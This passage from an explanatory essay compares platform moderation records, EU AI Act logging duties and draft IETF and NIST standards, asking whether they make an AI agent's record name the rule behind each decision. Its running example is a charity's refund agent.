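In a 2021 case, Facebook removed a comment containing a meme about the Turkish government and the Armenian genocide, citing its rule on cruel and insensitive content. After the user appealed, Facebook relied on its hate speech rule instead but didn't tell the user. The Oversight Board restored the comment and noted that Facebook's internal instructions had an exception for satire that its public rules did not mention. The Board recommended publishing the exception, and Facebook did.

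Another 2021 case revealed that the company had lost one of its rules. Instagram had removed a post about the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Internal guidance from 2017 allowed such posts, but the company failed to transfer it to a new review system in 2018. For three years, its reviewers enforced the general rule without this exception. Each citation of the general rule could have looked correct, so the charity needs to log the text its agent actually received.

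The Board's 2022 annual report covers 191 recommendations made between January 2021 and early April 2023. Meta had fully or partly carried out, or reported progress on, about two-thirds of them. This figure is several years old, and because it combines finished work with work in progress, it doesn't show how many rules had changed.

Changes could also take years to produce measured results. In January 2021, the Board asked for improvements to software that had removed an Instagram post showing symptoms of breast cancer. The annual report gives results for a month in February and March 2023, when the improved software sent about 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of deleting them. The charity's manager can test an amendment much faster by replaying a night's decisions.

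### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. None of the five articles below requires the record to name a rule for each decision.

| Article | Main duty | Must a record name the rule applied? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime | No |
| 19 | The provider must keep logs under its control for at least six months | No |
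| 26 | The organisation using the system must keep logs under its control for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it | No |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias | No |
| 86 | The organisation using the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision to certain affected people | No, although an explanation might mention a rule |

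According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the logging and oversight duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 86 applies to most Annex III uses, but only to decisions that significantly affect a person.

The charity's refund agent would probably fall outside these duties. The duties would probably apply if the charity used an agent to screen job applicants, but a log could meet Article 12 without showing which hiring criterion led to a rejection. An explanation under Article 86 might include the criterion, but the agent's operator could write that explanation after the decision.

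### What the draft standards ask for

Technical standards could fill this gap, but current drafts do so only partly. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working-group draft, known as AIMS, on authorising AI agents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that AIMS requires audit records to have at least seven fields and to be protected against undetected changes. The required fields include the action requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. Under AIMS, policies should be versioned and reviewable, but each organisation chooses its own policy and decides what counts as compliance.

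Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a more detailed format in an individual Internet-Draft. Every record would have eleven required fields:

- identifiers for the record, the agent and the session, plus the agent's software version
- the time
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- how strongly the system had verified the agent's identity
- the identifier and hash of the previous record

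A record of a decision must also state the type of decision. The agent may add its confidence, the number of alternatives it considered, a hash of its reasoning, and the policy or rule that governed the decision. Naming the policy or rule is close to citing a clause, but it is optional, and the record has no separate field for the version of the text.

Sharif requires a hash of the values sent in each tool call, not the values themselves. This protects personal data, but a record of decision 117 could meet the format without stating the amount or any of the dates in readable form. The manager would need a separate record of those details to check the refund.

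Neither IETF document creates a legal duty. Internet-Drafts are works in progress that last at most six months, and the first version of Sharif's draft expired on 29 September 2026. The draft also states that the AI Act's logging duties begin in August 2026, which is now out of date.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance and has two relevant drafts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes NIST AI 300-1 as covering only the documentation of datasets and models, leaving whole systems to future work, and NIST AI 200-2 as concerning evaluation. Neither draft is aimed at an agent's record of individual decisions.

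### Where the comparison with an agent's owner fails

The DSA statements show that organisations can cite a rule for millions of decisions a day and still explain very few of them. The charity's full entry for decision 117 explains the decision by giving the dates as well as the clause.

Platforms, unlike the charity, also write for users who may challenge a decision and regulators who may penalise them, so a vague reason can be safer than a precise one. The charity's manager wants the log for her own use and can change its format if the entries are too vague. She can also see the order and the emails, whereas the public database excludes the restricted content. If she doubts that a clause influenced the agent, she can run a swap test, which outsiders can't do with a platform's past decisions.

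People may still write careless or misleading entries in her log if others use it to judge their work. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability. Most of those who noticed changes in their organisation described them as positive, but some said colleagues falsified records, adjusted their content or timing, or classified events favourably.

The legal systems also have readers with a personal reason to question the explanation, such as a refused borrower or a user whose post is removed. The Oversight Board learns of many faulty rules through users' appeals. The charity lacks this important check because only the manager reads the log, and she sees only part of it.

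The charity could gain some of that scrutiny by including the clause and the relevant dates in every refusal. The replay showed that the agent had refused three buyers because it counted the 30 days from the order date. If the refusal emails had included that reason, any of the three could have replied that the parcel arrived late, and the manager might have learned of the ambiguity without finding decision 117.
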